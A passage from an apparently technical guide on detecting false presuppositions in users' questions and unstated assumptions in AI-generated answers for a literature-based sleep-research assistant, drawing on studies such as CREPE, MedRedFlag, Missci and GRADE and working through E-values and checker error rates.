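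Other assumptions don't appear in the question's wording. *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025) gives the example "Why can bald people grow beards?" Bald people can grow beards, so the question has a true answer, but someone who asks it may believe that facial hair and head hair are the same. Belnap and Steel's definition doesn't cover this belief, and a system can correct the belief only by guessing what the user thinks. The definition also doesn't cover assumptions that the answer adds, like the causal one in the shift-work example, so those need a separate check.

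### False or only unverified

A question's presupposition can be false, or the corpus may lack the evidence to confirm it. Kim and colleagues studied the second problem. They called a presupposition verifiable if a given Wikipedia article stated or implied it. One of their examples is a search for the stock symbol of Mars, the confectionery company. Mars has no stock symbol because it isn't publicly traded, but an article about the company might not mention either fact.

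As Kim and colleagues point out, people rarely write down what is not the case. A corpus will therefore often neither support nor contradict a false presupposition. It may also omit a true one that every author considers too obvious to state. A system that treats a claim's absence from the corpus as proof that it is false makes the closed-world assumption.

Estimates of how common these problems are depend on which questions are counted. Kim and colleagues examined 100 Google searches phrased as "who", "what" or similar questions that the paired Wikipedia article couldn't answer. Both annotators agreed that 30% were unanswerable because of an unverifiable presupposition. Questions of this form make up about 69% of the dataset the searches came from, so the researchers put the share among all unanswerable questions at 21%. About half the questions in the dataset are unanswerable, which makes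 the share of all questions about 11%.

In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) looked for false presuppositions in about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They used the most upvoted reply to decide whether each question had one, and about 25% did. Another team that used the same forum found only 10%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to that team leaving out questions whose presuppositions the reply only partly rejected. By the *CREPE* definition, fewer than 5% of the Google searches in the dataset that Kim and colleagues used have a false presupposition.

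The closest evidence for a literature-based system comes from questions that experts in language technology asked about research papers in their own field. Yu and colleagues sampled 50 questions that the papers supposedly couldn't answer. Two turned out to be answerable, and 12 of the other 48 (25%) had a false presupposition. For example, one expert asked how many annotators had taken part in a study that built its dataset automatically. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 15% to 39%. Yu and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because it takes expertise to spot such mistakes and people outside the field would probably make more. But the figure covers only questions the papers couldn't answer, so the share among all questions could well be lower.

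People also disagree about which presuppositions are false. Two people who labelled *CREPE* questions by searching the web scored 70.9 on a scale where perfect agreement with the reference labels is 100. They scored 85.1 when they could see the most upvoted reply. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the errors made without the reply and attributed 43% to genuine disagreement about what the question meant or whether the mistake mattered. Another 23% came from conflicting information on websites.

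### From question to response

The standard procedure has four steps. In Wang and Blanco's version, a language model first turns the question into a statement. The phone-light question becomes "Phone light at bedtime causes insomnia." GPT-4 did this correctly for 89% to 98% of the questions in three test sets. A fact-checker can then test the statement, but the rewording can remove clues about what the user believes. For example, "Bald people can grow beards" is true, so checking it would not reveal a problem with the question.

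In the second step, a model extracts the presuppositions from the original question. Wang and Blanco use the broader term "atomic assumptions", which includes beliefs that the question only suggests. GPT-4o produced an average of 4.7 assumptions per question, and nearly all of them were valid. Nobody knows how many it missed, because there is no complete list to compare with.

The third step is to look for evidence about each assumption. The table shows this step for the phone-light question, with invented findings for the sleep corpus.

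| Extracted assumption | What the corpus contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People look at phones at bedtime | Surveys in which many people report doing so | Supported |
| Light from a phone can affect sleep | Trials in which a bright screen delayed sleep by a few minutes | Supported |
| The light matters, and not only what people read or watch | Trials that changed the brightness and kept the content the same | Supported |
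| Phone light causes insomnia | No study that lasted long enough to diagnose insomnia | Not covered |

Wang and Blanco's own procedure labels each assumption either "true" or "false", and treats the whole question as faulty if any assumption is false. If the checker labelled the last assumption "false" because no paper confirmed it, the system would report that phone light doesn't cause insomnia, which the corpus doesn't show either.

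In the fourth step, the system bases its answer on the verdicts. If the papers supported every assumption, it could explain the mechanism immediately. If long trials had found no meaningful effect on insomnia, it should correct the user first. Given the evidence in the table, it should qualify its answer: "Bright screens delay sleep by a few minutes in trials. The search found no study of whether phone light leads to insomnia." It can then explain how light might delay sleep, because the papers support that effect.

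Kim and colleagues tested whether people like being told which presupposition of their question could not be verified. Five raters compared four types of response to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. They preferred "we could not verify that", followed by the presupposition, to both a bare statement that the question was unanswerable and the output of a system that searched all of Wikipedia. But the researchers had picked out the failed presuppositions and written the explanations by hand. Their best automatic checker was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label.

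Finding the right evidence has a large effect on accuracy. On one set of search-engine questions, half of which had a false assumption, GPT-4o classified 72.3% correctly without evidence. Sentences that Wang and Blanco retrieved from Wikipedia raised this to 76.5%, and evidence chosen by people raised it to 86.0%. Splitting the question into assumptions made less difference. It scored about two points higher than a single prompt on one test set and less than one point higher on *CREPE*, but lower on the search-engine questions. Its main advantage is that it shows which assumption failed.

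A builder can improve retrieval by searching for each presupposition separately. Searching for the phone-light question as the user typed it will favour papers on mechanisms, many of which may take the effect for granted. Searching for "effect of phone light on insomnia" is more likely to find studies that tested whether the light has that effect. In *CREPE*, poor retrieval caused 86% of the cases where the best retrieval-based detector missed a false presupposition. In about a third of the misses, the detector had found passages on the right topic that had no bearing on the mistake.

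### Why better detection can make a system worse

Most research has measured how many false presuppositions a method catches. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) also measured how often each method objects to questions with nothing wrong with them. It compared several methods on four sets of questions, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four small open-weight models. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones.

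The table shows the effect for Gemini 3 Flash when it answered 200 questions about cancer with no passages to consult. Of these questions, 100 contained a false presupposition and 100 did not. A false presupposition counts as corrected if the answer scored 4 or 5 on the study's five-point scale. A question without one counts as challenged if the answer scored 1 or 2 on a matching scale.

| Method | False presuppositions corrected | Sound questions challenged |
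|---|---|---|
| Answer the question directly | 29% | 0% |
| Use a prompt that software tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 3% |
| Tell the model to look for errors first | 54% | 27% |
| Extract presuppositions and check each one | 57% | 32% |
| Use a prompt tuned only on questions with false presuppositions | 97% | 75% |
| Ask first whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 95% |

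Asking the model first whether the question contains a false assumption leads it to object to almost every question, so its objections carry almost no information. The last two methods look excellent only when the middle column is read alone.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the checking step on its own. They gave the models presuppositions that people had already extracted, so mistakes in extraction couldn't affect the result. Without passages, Gemini 3 Flash judged 93 of 100 false presuppositions correctly but only 38 of 116 true ones, or 33%. The small models were also biased towards judging presuppositions false. One of them, Olmo 3 7B, identified every false presupposition but also rejected 83% of the true ones.

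### What happens over 1,000 questions

How much these errors matter depends on how many questions have a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% had one. The sample is small, so the true share could be between about 8% and 21%.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 130 have a false presupposition. At the rates for Gemini 3 Flash, the checker correctly challenges 93% of those 130, or about 121, and wrongly challenges 67% of the other 870, or about 585. Only 121 of its 706 challenges, or 17%, are justified.

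This calculation assumes that each question has only one presupposition, but GPT-4o extracted nearly five per question. If one rejection is enough to flag a question, a checker that wrongly rejected only 5% of true presuppositions would flag 23% of sound questions with five each, assuming its errors were independent. The calculation also applies error rates from cancer questions to a base rate from general conversations. Gemini 3 Flash judged 74% of true presuppositions correctly on simple facts from the database Wikidata, so its challenges would be right more often on easier subjects.

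The results for complete answers are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on the assumption that each question has one presupposition. If 13% of questions contained a false presupposition, extracting and checking presuppositions would produce about 74 justified corrections and 278 unjustified challenges per 1,000 questions, so 21% of the total would be justified. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question would produce 65 justified corrections and 26 unjustified challenges, so 71% would be justified.

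Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is the best method overall. They weight the two average scores by how common each kind of question is:

overall score = 0.13 × (score with a false presupposition) + 0.87 × (score without one)

In the detailed results, however, Gemini 3 Flash averages 4.65 out of 5 on the cancer questions across all four evidence settings, whether it answers directly or uses the prompt tuned on both kinds of question. The tuned prompt might do less well on other question sets, since it was tuned on questions from the same set. Gemini 3 Flash also served as the judge, and its scoring of the cancer questions was not checked against human raters because those questions require medical expertise. Still, a builder who tunes a prompt should include sound questions.

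A builder can also work out how accurate the checker needs to be. If 13% of questions contain a false presupposition and the checker catches 93% of these, it must wrongly challenge no more than 3.5% of sound questions for at least four out of five of its challenges to be justified. If it kept rejecting 67% of true presuppositions, 42% of questions would need to contain a false one for even half of its challenges to be right.

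### Why the checker rejects what it can't confirm

The checker's prompt allows only the answers "true" and "false". Wang and colleagues conclude that a model tends to answer "false" when it can't confirm a claim.

Missing evidence may only partly explain why models misjudge presuppositions. When Gemini 3 Flash received four retrieved passages, its accuracy on true presuppositions about cancer fell from 33% to 27%. With web search, its accuracy was 31%, and reasoning before answering lowered it in every setting. Wang and colleagues cite a separate finding that language models tend to reject presuppositions whether or not they are true. A model with that bias could misjudge a claim even when given good evidence.

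Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. In one question, a man says that his pregnant wife's oncologist recommended ending the pregnancy before treating her breast cancer. The researchers recorded the presupposition as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment". This is doubtful as a general claim, though it may be true as a report of one doctor's advice, and the researchers prompted the checker to judge it without the rest of the question. Builders should therefore keep the patient, the setting and the source of the advice in each extracted presupposition.

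### Three verdicts instead of two

The checker should be able to return "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". It should quote a passage for either of the first two, and return "not covered" if it has none to quote. A study that failed to find a statistically significant effect isn't enough for "contradicted", for the reasons Altman and Bland gave. If some papers support the presupposition and others contradict it, the checker should report the disagreement instead of choosing one verdict.

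None of these studies tested a check with three verdicts, so its benefit is uncertain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of the 585 wrong challenges became "not covered", along with half of the 121 right ones, because papers seldom deny false claims outright. About 60 right challenges and 59 wrong ones would remain, so the share that were right would rise from 17% to about half. But nearly 590 of the 1,000 questions would have a presupposition marked "not covered". If the system mentioned every one, users would soon stop reading the warnings.

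The scoring scale that Wang and colleagues used suggests when a warning is worthwhile. If the presupposition is false, an answer that ignores it scores 1 and one that says it needs verification scores 3. If the presupposition is true, a plain answer scores 5 and one with a brief, unnecessary qualification scores 4. A qualification therefore gains two points when the presupposition is false and loses one when it is true. If p is the probability that it is false, qualifying the answer raises the expected score when

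2p > 1 − p

which means when p is above one-third. The system can answer normally when an uncovered presupposition is probably true, such as that people use phones at bedtime. It should mention one that is doubtful and that the answer depends on, such as that phone light causes insomnia.

To test the check, a builder can take claims that the corpus supports, write a false version of each, and count how many true and false claims the checker labels correctly. The builder can then remove the papers that support a true claim, as Fischer and colleagues did when they tested for missing answers. If nothing else in the corpus bears on the claim, the verdict should change from "supported" to "not covered". A change to "contradicted" shows that the checker treats missing evidence as evidence against the claim.

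A simple way to spot a faulty checker in a running system is to track the share of questions it challenges. The two-verdict checker in the example would challenge 71% of questions when only 13% should be challenged. A builder can detect such a gap by labelling a sample of users' questions by hand, without checking every verdict. The system should log each presupposition with its verdict and quotation, so that a reviewer can tell whether it extracted a claim the user never made, missed the relevant paper or misread it.

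### When a false belief is dangerous

The one-third threshold is based on giving equal weight to points lost on false and true presuppositions. In medicine, an unnecessary warning may take a few seconds to read, while an answer that accepts a false belief could lead to injury. If the points gained by warning about a false presupposition counted ten times as much, a warning would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a false presupposition was above about 5%.

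Doctors often decline to answer a question as asked. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients' questions. In each case, the clinician corrected a false or unsafe assumption and then addressed the patient's real problem. The researchers put the same questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models often answered the questions as asked, sometimes even after pointing out the mistake.

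In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how best to remove a splinter from it. She needs urgent medical care, because infections in diabetic feet can become serious quickly. GPT-5's response included a warning not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for removing it. This response would have passed a check that looked only for a correction, so Sambara and colleagues also measured whether a response still acted on the false assumption. For each test question, a doctor specified what the response must not contain, in this case a description of how to remove a splinter.

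The sleep assistant would need the same rule for questions such as "How much of my sleeping pill should I take if I've had wine?", which presupposes that some dose is safe with alcohol. Even if the retrieved papers don't cover that combination, the system should say that it can be dangerous and direct the user to a pharmacist or doctor. It should not give a dose, with or without a caveat.

It isn't clear how often medical questions need this treatment. Wang and colleagues caution that their 13% may be too low for medicine and law, where ordinary users know less. The final *MedRedFlag* dataset contains only 1,103 of 33,090 questions, or 3.3%, but it includes a question only if a clinician chose to redirect the patient, and it leaves out cases that depended on information missing from the original post.

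The selection process probably missed some cases as well. A doctor reviewed 60 of the questions it had not flagged and found one that belonged in the dataset. That error rate is low, but across roughly 32,000 unflagged questions it would mean more than 500 missed cases, about half as many again as the dataset contains. An estimate from a single case is very rough, so a builder of a medical system would do better to have clinicians label a few hundred of its own users' questions. The clinicians should record separately which presuppositions are false and which would be dangerous to accept, since the second group justifies a much lower threshold for challenging the user.

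## Finding the assumptions an answer rests on

An answer adds assumptions of its own to those in the question. Suppose the sleep assistant drafts this reply about how many hours shift workers should sleep to avoid heart disease (the findings are invented):

1. In a study that followed 50,000 adults, most of whom worked days, those who slept under six hours developed heart disease 1.5 times as often as those who slept seven to eight.
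2. In a survey, night-shift workers averaged under six hours of sleep.
3. Adults need at least seven hours of sleep.
4. Shift workers should therefore sleep seven to eight hours to avoid heart disease.

Every sentence cites one or both of the same two papers, and both papers exist. But neither paper tested whether people who slept longer avoided heart disease, and most of the 50,000 adults were not shift workers.

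### What an answer can assume

A transferred finding applies a result to a species, population, outcome or time that the researchers didn't study. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, analyse a claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. People who made the claim cited a study in which chloroquine reduced infection with the earlier SARS virus, but that study included no experiments on humans. The claim therefore depends on the laboratory result also holding for hydroxychloroquine, the virus that causes COVID-19 and human patients.

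Small changes of wording can hide a transfer. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) points out that a result stated in the past tense describes one sample, whereas the present tense suggests that it holds generally. For example, "participants slept longer" can become "melatonin lengthens sleep". A citation can also hide a transfer. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes chemistry agents that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

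Some assumptions come from the generator's memory, like the third sentence of the draft, which its citation doesn't support.

Other assumptions are conditions that a study can't test on its own data. An observational study of sleep and heart disease must assume no unmeasured confounding, which means that no unrecorded factor affects both. Stress at work could be such a factor, and if the researchers never measured it, their data can't show how much of the link it explains.

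Missing data cause a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 workers join a study and 200 drop out. Of the 800 who stay, 80 develop heart disease, or 10%. If the dropouts fell ill at the same rate, the total is 100 cases. If 30% of them fell ill, perhaps because poor health made them leave, the total is 140. The researchers see the same data in both cases. Statisticians often assume that such data are "missing at random", meaning that people who dropped out fell ill as often as people who stayed and had similar records, but the recorded data alone can't confirm this.

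Findings applied to a different setting and claims recalled from memory are usually unverified, so the system should search for evidence about them. Some assumptions can't be verified from the study's own data, such as that there is no unmeasured confounding or that data are missing at random. Searching the same paper again won't help, but other evidence might. Hospital records could show what happened to participants who dropped out, and a randomised trial would remove the need to assume that the researchers had measured every confounder.

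### Working through the draft

The check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, including its conclusion.
2. Use an entailment model to test whether each claim follows from the passage it cites. The model labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or neither.
3. If the passages don't entail the conclusion, write down the premise that would complete the argument.
4. Classify that premise by kind, and as unverified or unverifiable.
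5. Ask whether the conclusion would change if the premise were false.

The first two sentences of the draft pass the entailment test, while the third and fourth fail. The table shows what the argument needs.

| Premise | Kind | Status | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured factor explains the link between short sleep and heart disease | Untestable condition | Unverifiable from the study's data | The link may not be causal |
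| The link holds in shift workers | Transferred finding | Unverified; a study of shift workers could test it | The advice may not apply to them |
| Short sleepers who start sleeping longer lower their risk | Transferred finding | Unverified; a trial could test it | The advice doesn't work |
| Dropouts fell ill as often as similar people who stayed | Untestable condition | Unverifiable from the study's data | The true ratio may be higher or lower than 1.5 |
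| Adults need at least seven hours of sleep | Claim from memory | Unverified; a search could find a source | The conclusion stands, because the study supplies the figure |

The system can delete the sentence it wrote from memory, since the conclusion doesn't need it. It can't delete the others, so it has to weaken the conclusion: "Among adults who mostly worked days, those who slept under six hours had more heart disease. The search found no study that tested whether sleeping longer lowers the risk, in shift workers or anyone else."

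The third step is the hardest. Glockner and colleagues express it as a logical argument in which one accurate premise, p₀, doesn't support a claim c until someone adds further premises:

{p₀, p₁, …, pₙ} ⇒ c

A system can test a proposed premise by running the entailment model with and without it. The conclusion should follow only when the premise is present. But the model that writes the premise can always pass this test by restating the inference as a conditional, such as "if short sleepers have more heart disease, shift workers should sleep longer". Its instructions should therefore require a premise about the world that a study could in principle support or contradict.

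People also overlook premises. Glockner and colleagues reconstructed 184 false health claims that misused a scientific publication, and found 435 gaps in reasoning, an average of 2.4 per claim. On the 70 claims that all three annotators completed, each annotator found an average of 72.5% of the gaps on the final list. The true share is probably lower, because that list came from the same annotators and covered only the main flaws that professional fact-checkers had described. Listing premises several times and merging the results should catch more of them. Every claim in the dataset was false, so the dataset can't show how often a checker would find gaps in a sound argument.

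### What an E-value does and doesn't show

An unverifiable assumption can still be more or less plausible. The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. It expresses that strength as a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another.

Suppose a confounder is linked to short sleep by a risk ratio of a and to heart disease by a risk ratio of b. It can inflate the observed ratio by at most

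ab / (a + b − 1)

To find the E-value, set a and b to the same number, E, and ask when the inflation equals the whole observed ratio, RR. Solving E² / (2E − 1) = RR gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the assumed risk ratio of 1.5, this is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37. A confounder linked to both short sleep and heart disease by risk ratios of 2.37 could account for the entire association even if sleep had no effect, but one with weaker links to both could not.

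The two links don't have to be equal, so a confounder need not reach 2.37 on both. If the ratio for one link is 4, the other needs to be only 1.8, because 4 × 1.8 / (4 + 1.8 − 1) is also 1.5. A weaker confounder could still explain part of the association. With a ratio of 1.5 for each link, it could inflate the result by a factor of up to 1.125, so the true ratio might be as low as 1.33.

The E-value also doesn't show whether such a confounder exists. Two studies with a risk ratio of 1.5 have the same E-value even if one adjusted for smoking, income and earlier illness and the other adjusted for nothing. The second is much easier to doubt because the missing confounder could be smoking. The E-value doesn't cover dropouts, badly measured sleep or the possibility that early heart disease was already disturbing people's sleep. The assumption still can't be verified, but a reader who knows the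 subject can judge whether a confounder of that strength is likely.

A system that calculates E-values should also report one for the confidence limit nearest to no effect, as *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* explains. If the 95% interval ran from 1.2 to 1.9, the E-value for the lower limit would be 1.69, so a confounder much too weak to explain away the estimate itself could still make the result compatible with no effect.

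The system must also identify what kind of ratio the paper reports. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, the E-value formula can be applied directly to an odds ratio when fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome. When the outcome is more common, the formula uses the square root of the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 1.5 gives an E-value of 1.75 instead of 2.37. Software that copied "1.5" from an abstract without checking would make such a finding look more robust than it is.

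A system that only collects the limitations authors state can miss confounding, because papers don't always mention it. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, discuss a sample of 69 papers from journals that had also published E-values, of which 52 apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding.

### How reviewers judge transferred findings

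Medical reviewers already have a method for handling findings from the wrong population or about the wrong outcome. GRADE, a widely used system, rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating for "indirectness" when the available studies differ from the question in a way that probably changes the effect. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) compares the studies with the question on four elements: the people, the treatment, what it is compared with and the outcome.

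Some of these mismatches are more serious than others. Guyatt and colleagues consider differences between populations unlikely to justify a lower rating, because the relative effect of a treatment seldom varies much between groups of patients. They are more concerned about differences in treatment, and more still about comparisons with a placebo when an effective drug exists. The most serious concern is usually a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, because treatments that improve surrogates often fail to help patients. If the sleep papers had measured blood pressure instead of heart disease, that would probably be a bigger problem than the participants' age.

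Population differences matter when there is a specific reason to expect a different effect. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised the new variants much less well. A guideline panel concluded that the trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. A literature-based system could still retrieve the original trials, and an accurate summary of them would pass an entailment check. To avoid treating the trials as good evidence for the new variants, the system has to compare the date and variant in the study with those in the question.

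The age of evidence also matters for treatments that depend on behaviour. In *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, a review of ways to help people stop taking sedatives and sleeping pills, pre-2000 evidence on non-drug methods was expected to be indirect. People may react differently now to educational leaflets sent by post, for example.

Indirect evidence can be better than the available direct evidence. In an example from Guyatt and colleagues, reviewers wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than tissue valves in patients on dialysis. The direct studies provided only very low-certainty evidence. Because patients with mechanical valves need long-term blood thinners, the reviewers combined the results of five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding.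 Even after lowering the rating because this evidence was indirect, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves cause more bleeding.

The sufficiency rater would reject the dialysis study as an answer about melatonin after a kidney transplant. GRADE allows a system to report the study anyway, with lower certainty. Guyatt and colleagues criticise guideline authors who conclude that there is no evidence when they have looked only for direct evidence. They add that a drug's harms often carry over between illnesses better than its benefits do. The assistant could therefore give more weight to the study's findings on side effects than to its findings on benefits, unless it found a reason to expect different side effects after a transplant, such as an interaction with anti-rejection drugs.

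These ratings are expert judgements. A language model can list the mismatches, but a builder would have to compare the model's ratings with reviewers' ratings before trusting them.

### An automated audit of scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, February 2026) describes a pipeline that automates part of this check. The paper is separate from the one by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues with the same main title. In the pipeline, a language model splits a claim or question into the minimal conditions that a valid conclusion requires, usually two to four. It marks some of them as critical, meaning the conclusion fails if they do.

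A separate entailment model then compares each condition with every sentence of evidence. It keeps the highest entailment and contradiction scores for each condition, and fixed thresholds turn these into "supported", "contradicted" or "missing". For claims, the pipeline answers "refutes" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "supports" if the evidence supports all of them, and "not enough information" otherwise. For questions, it needs support for only one critical condition to answer "yes", as long as the evidence contradicts none.

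The pipeline's confidence is the largest gap between the entailment and contradiction scores for any critical condition, and it declines to answer if this confidence is below a chosen threshold. The weakness is that one well-supported condition is enough to give a high confidence. Suppose the shift-work question produces two critical conditions. "Short sleepers have more heart disease" has a gap of 0.95, and "sleeping longer lowers the risk" has a gap of 0 because no sentence mentions it. The pipeline would answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.95, even though the answer depends on the second condition. The paper mentions using the smallest gap instead, which would give a confidence of 0, but reports no results for it.

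The researchers tested six language models on two datasets. PubMedQA contains yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, and SciFact contains scientific claims with evidence. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong at three answer rates. "Maybe" and "not enough information" count as answers here.

| Model | PubMedQA, 100% | PubMedQA, 90% | PubMedQA, 80% | SciFact, 100% | SciFact, 90% | SciFact, 80% |
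|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 59.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |

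Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that declining to answer substantially reduces error at moderate answer rates. But on PubMedQA, all six models got a slightly larger share of their answers wrong when they answered 80% and 90% of the questions than when they answered all of them. The researchers prove that declining more often can't raise the error rate if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. The pipeline's confidence apparently didn't meet that condition on these questions.

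The SciFact errors do fall, but every claim in that test must have had the label "not enough information". When the researchers switched off the audit, the pipeline fell back on its non-committal answer every time and scored 100%. The other scores are consistent with this, including the 0% when it had to give a definite answer. Either the sample happened to contain only such claims, or a mistake gave them all the same label. If the labels are right, the full pipeline reached a verdict on about 60% of claims when it should have reported that the evidence was insufficient. In either case, the test can't show how well the pipeline recognises claims that the evidence does support.

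Splitting also lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, from 55% when the pipeline checked each question whole to 35% for GPT-5.2 and 37.5% for Mistral Large. The researchers suggest that the unsplit version is more cautious and declines borderline cases, but that can't explain the gap, because they measured accuracy with every question answered.

A more likely cause is the number of comparisons. Three critical conditions and a ten-sentence abstract make 30 pairs. If the entailment model wrongly labelled 1% of pairs as contradictions, and its errors were independent, 26% of questions would receive a false "no".

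### When every sentence passes

Many entailment checks count a claim as supported if the document entails each of its components, a rule that appears in one of the prompts in *CLATTER* (2025). This is safe only if the components include the relationship between the facts. For example, an answer may correctly state that shift workers sleep little and that short sleepers have more heart disease, and both statements will pass. If the checker skips sentences beginning with "therefore" because they have no citation of their own, it never examines the inference drawn from those statements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

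*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) measured how often a correct-looking verdict lacks adequate support. Three small open-weight models labelled 68% to 76% of SciFact claims correctly. But when they answered "supported", the text they cited entailed the claim only 30% to 48% of the time, as judged by an automatic scorer. The scorer's precision was 98% against human evidence labels, so it seldom accepted bad support, but it may have rejected some good support.

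Splitting claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and checking each part, reduced accuracy in most tests. On FEVER, a set of general claims based on Wikipedia, one model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the extracted evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. A system should therefore use the parts to find what is missing, and judge the full claim separately.

Dey and Collomosse also describe "patchwork aggregation", where each document supports a different part of the claim but together they don't describe one coherent situation. The shift-work draft is an example, because one paper covers shift workers, the other covers heart disease in people who sleep seven to eight hours, and no paper covers shift workers who sleep that long. A grid of claims against papers makes the pattern visible. If no single paper covers the whole conclusion, the system should look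 for a joining premise.

Combining papers isn't always wrong, since that is the purpose of a synthesis. But the checker must not supply a missing link, which is also the rule for sufficient context. *CompareDR* (2026) includes this rule in a prompt that requires separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. If a second search finds a source for "adults need at least seven hours", the fact becomes supported, but the log still records that the original citation was wrong.

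Each part of a split claim also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part had its own matching evidence. When every part received the same general evidence, splitting barely raised F1 on that dataset and lowered it by about 0.07 on another.

### Invented assumptions and long lists

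A model prompted to find assumptions will tend to find some, just as models prompted to look for false presuppositions flagged sound questions. Suppose a trial randomly assigned shift workers to sleep longer and recorded fewer cases of heart disease. If the answer only reports that result, a warning about unmeasured confounding is a false alarm, because random assignment balances confounders on average. A builder can measure the problem by running the checker on answers that closely restate a single paper's findings, since nearly every joining premise it reports there will be invented.

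In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of how well language models predict experimental results, graders flag an assumption only if it is significant, unstated and unsupported by the materials provided. A checker can apply the same rule and quote the two statements that each assumption connects. If it can't identify them, or if the conclusion still follows without the assumption, the system should discard the assumption.

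Even a correct list of premises can be too long to use. The shift-work draft has five premises in four sentences, and a page of synthesis could easily have fifty, which would make the one that reverses the advice hard to find. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, describe a tool that inspects requests for physics analysis code and reports at most three high-risk phrases, each with two possible interpretations and a suggested rewording for each. A literature-based system could similarly rank its premises by how much they would change the conclusion, report the top three, and keep the rest in the log.

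Careful wording can replace some caveats. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the standard GRADE phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain". The system should still name the main reason for doubt, because readers can't tell from "may" whether the studies were small or involved the wrong people.

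### Duhem's objection

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised a problem that seems to make any list of an answer's assumptions endless. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with everything else the scientist used to derive the prediction, including theories about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

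The same applies to a trial in which melatonin fails to improve sleep. The drug may not work, the tablets may have contained too little of it, the participants may not have taken them, or the wrist monitors may have recorded lying still as sleep. Each of these explanations rests on further assumptions. A system that accepts an answer only after checking all its assumptions will therefore never accept a scientific answer.

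A system needs to report an assumption only if the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, and if there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a retraction notice, a high dropout rate or a population that differs from the user's. The first condition is the one usually given, and it rules out many assumptions. For instance, a slightly inaccurate monitor wouldn't alter advice based on a difference of two hours. The second condition is needed because some assumptions affect every conclusion. If the researchers had made up their data, no result would be reliable, but a warning about fraud on every answer would be useless.

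That reason can come from outside the cited paper, so the system has to look for it. It can search for each important premise separately, as it does for presuppositions, and change the premise's status when it finds evidence. It will still miss doubts nobody has published.

Duhem's point also explains why better studies still rest on some assumptions. Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 901 smokers to the drug nortriptyline or a placebo. Random assignment dealt with confounding, but after four weeks only 59% of the nortriptyline group were still taking their tablets. The trial therefore gave only indirect evidence about people who use the drug as intended. A trial of longer sleep in shift workers would have the same weakness if many of them couldn't sleep longer. The system would then have to replace its warning about confounding with one about adherence.

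## Recognising questions that no literature can settle

Better trials could replace many of the assumptions behind the shift-work answer with tested findings, but they couldn't settle the last of the sleep assistant's five questions, "Is it wrong to pay people to sleep less?" Even if trials established exactly how much sleep people lost in return for the money, and how many extra accidents and illnesses followed, a reader could accept these findings and still not know whether the payment was wrong.

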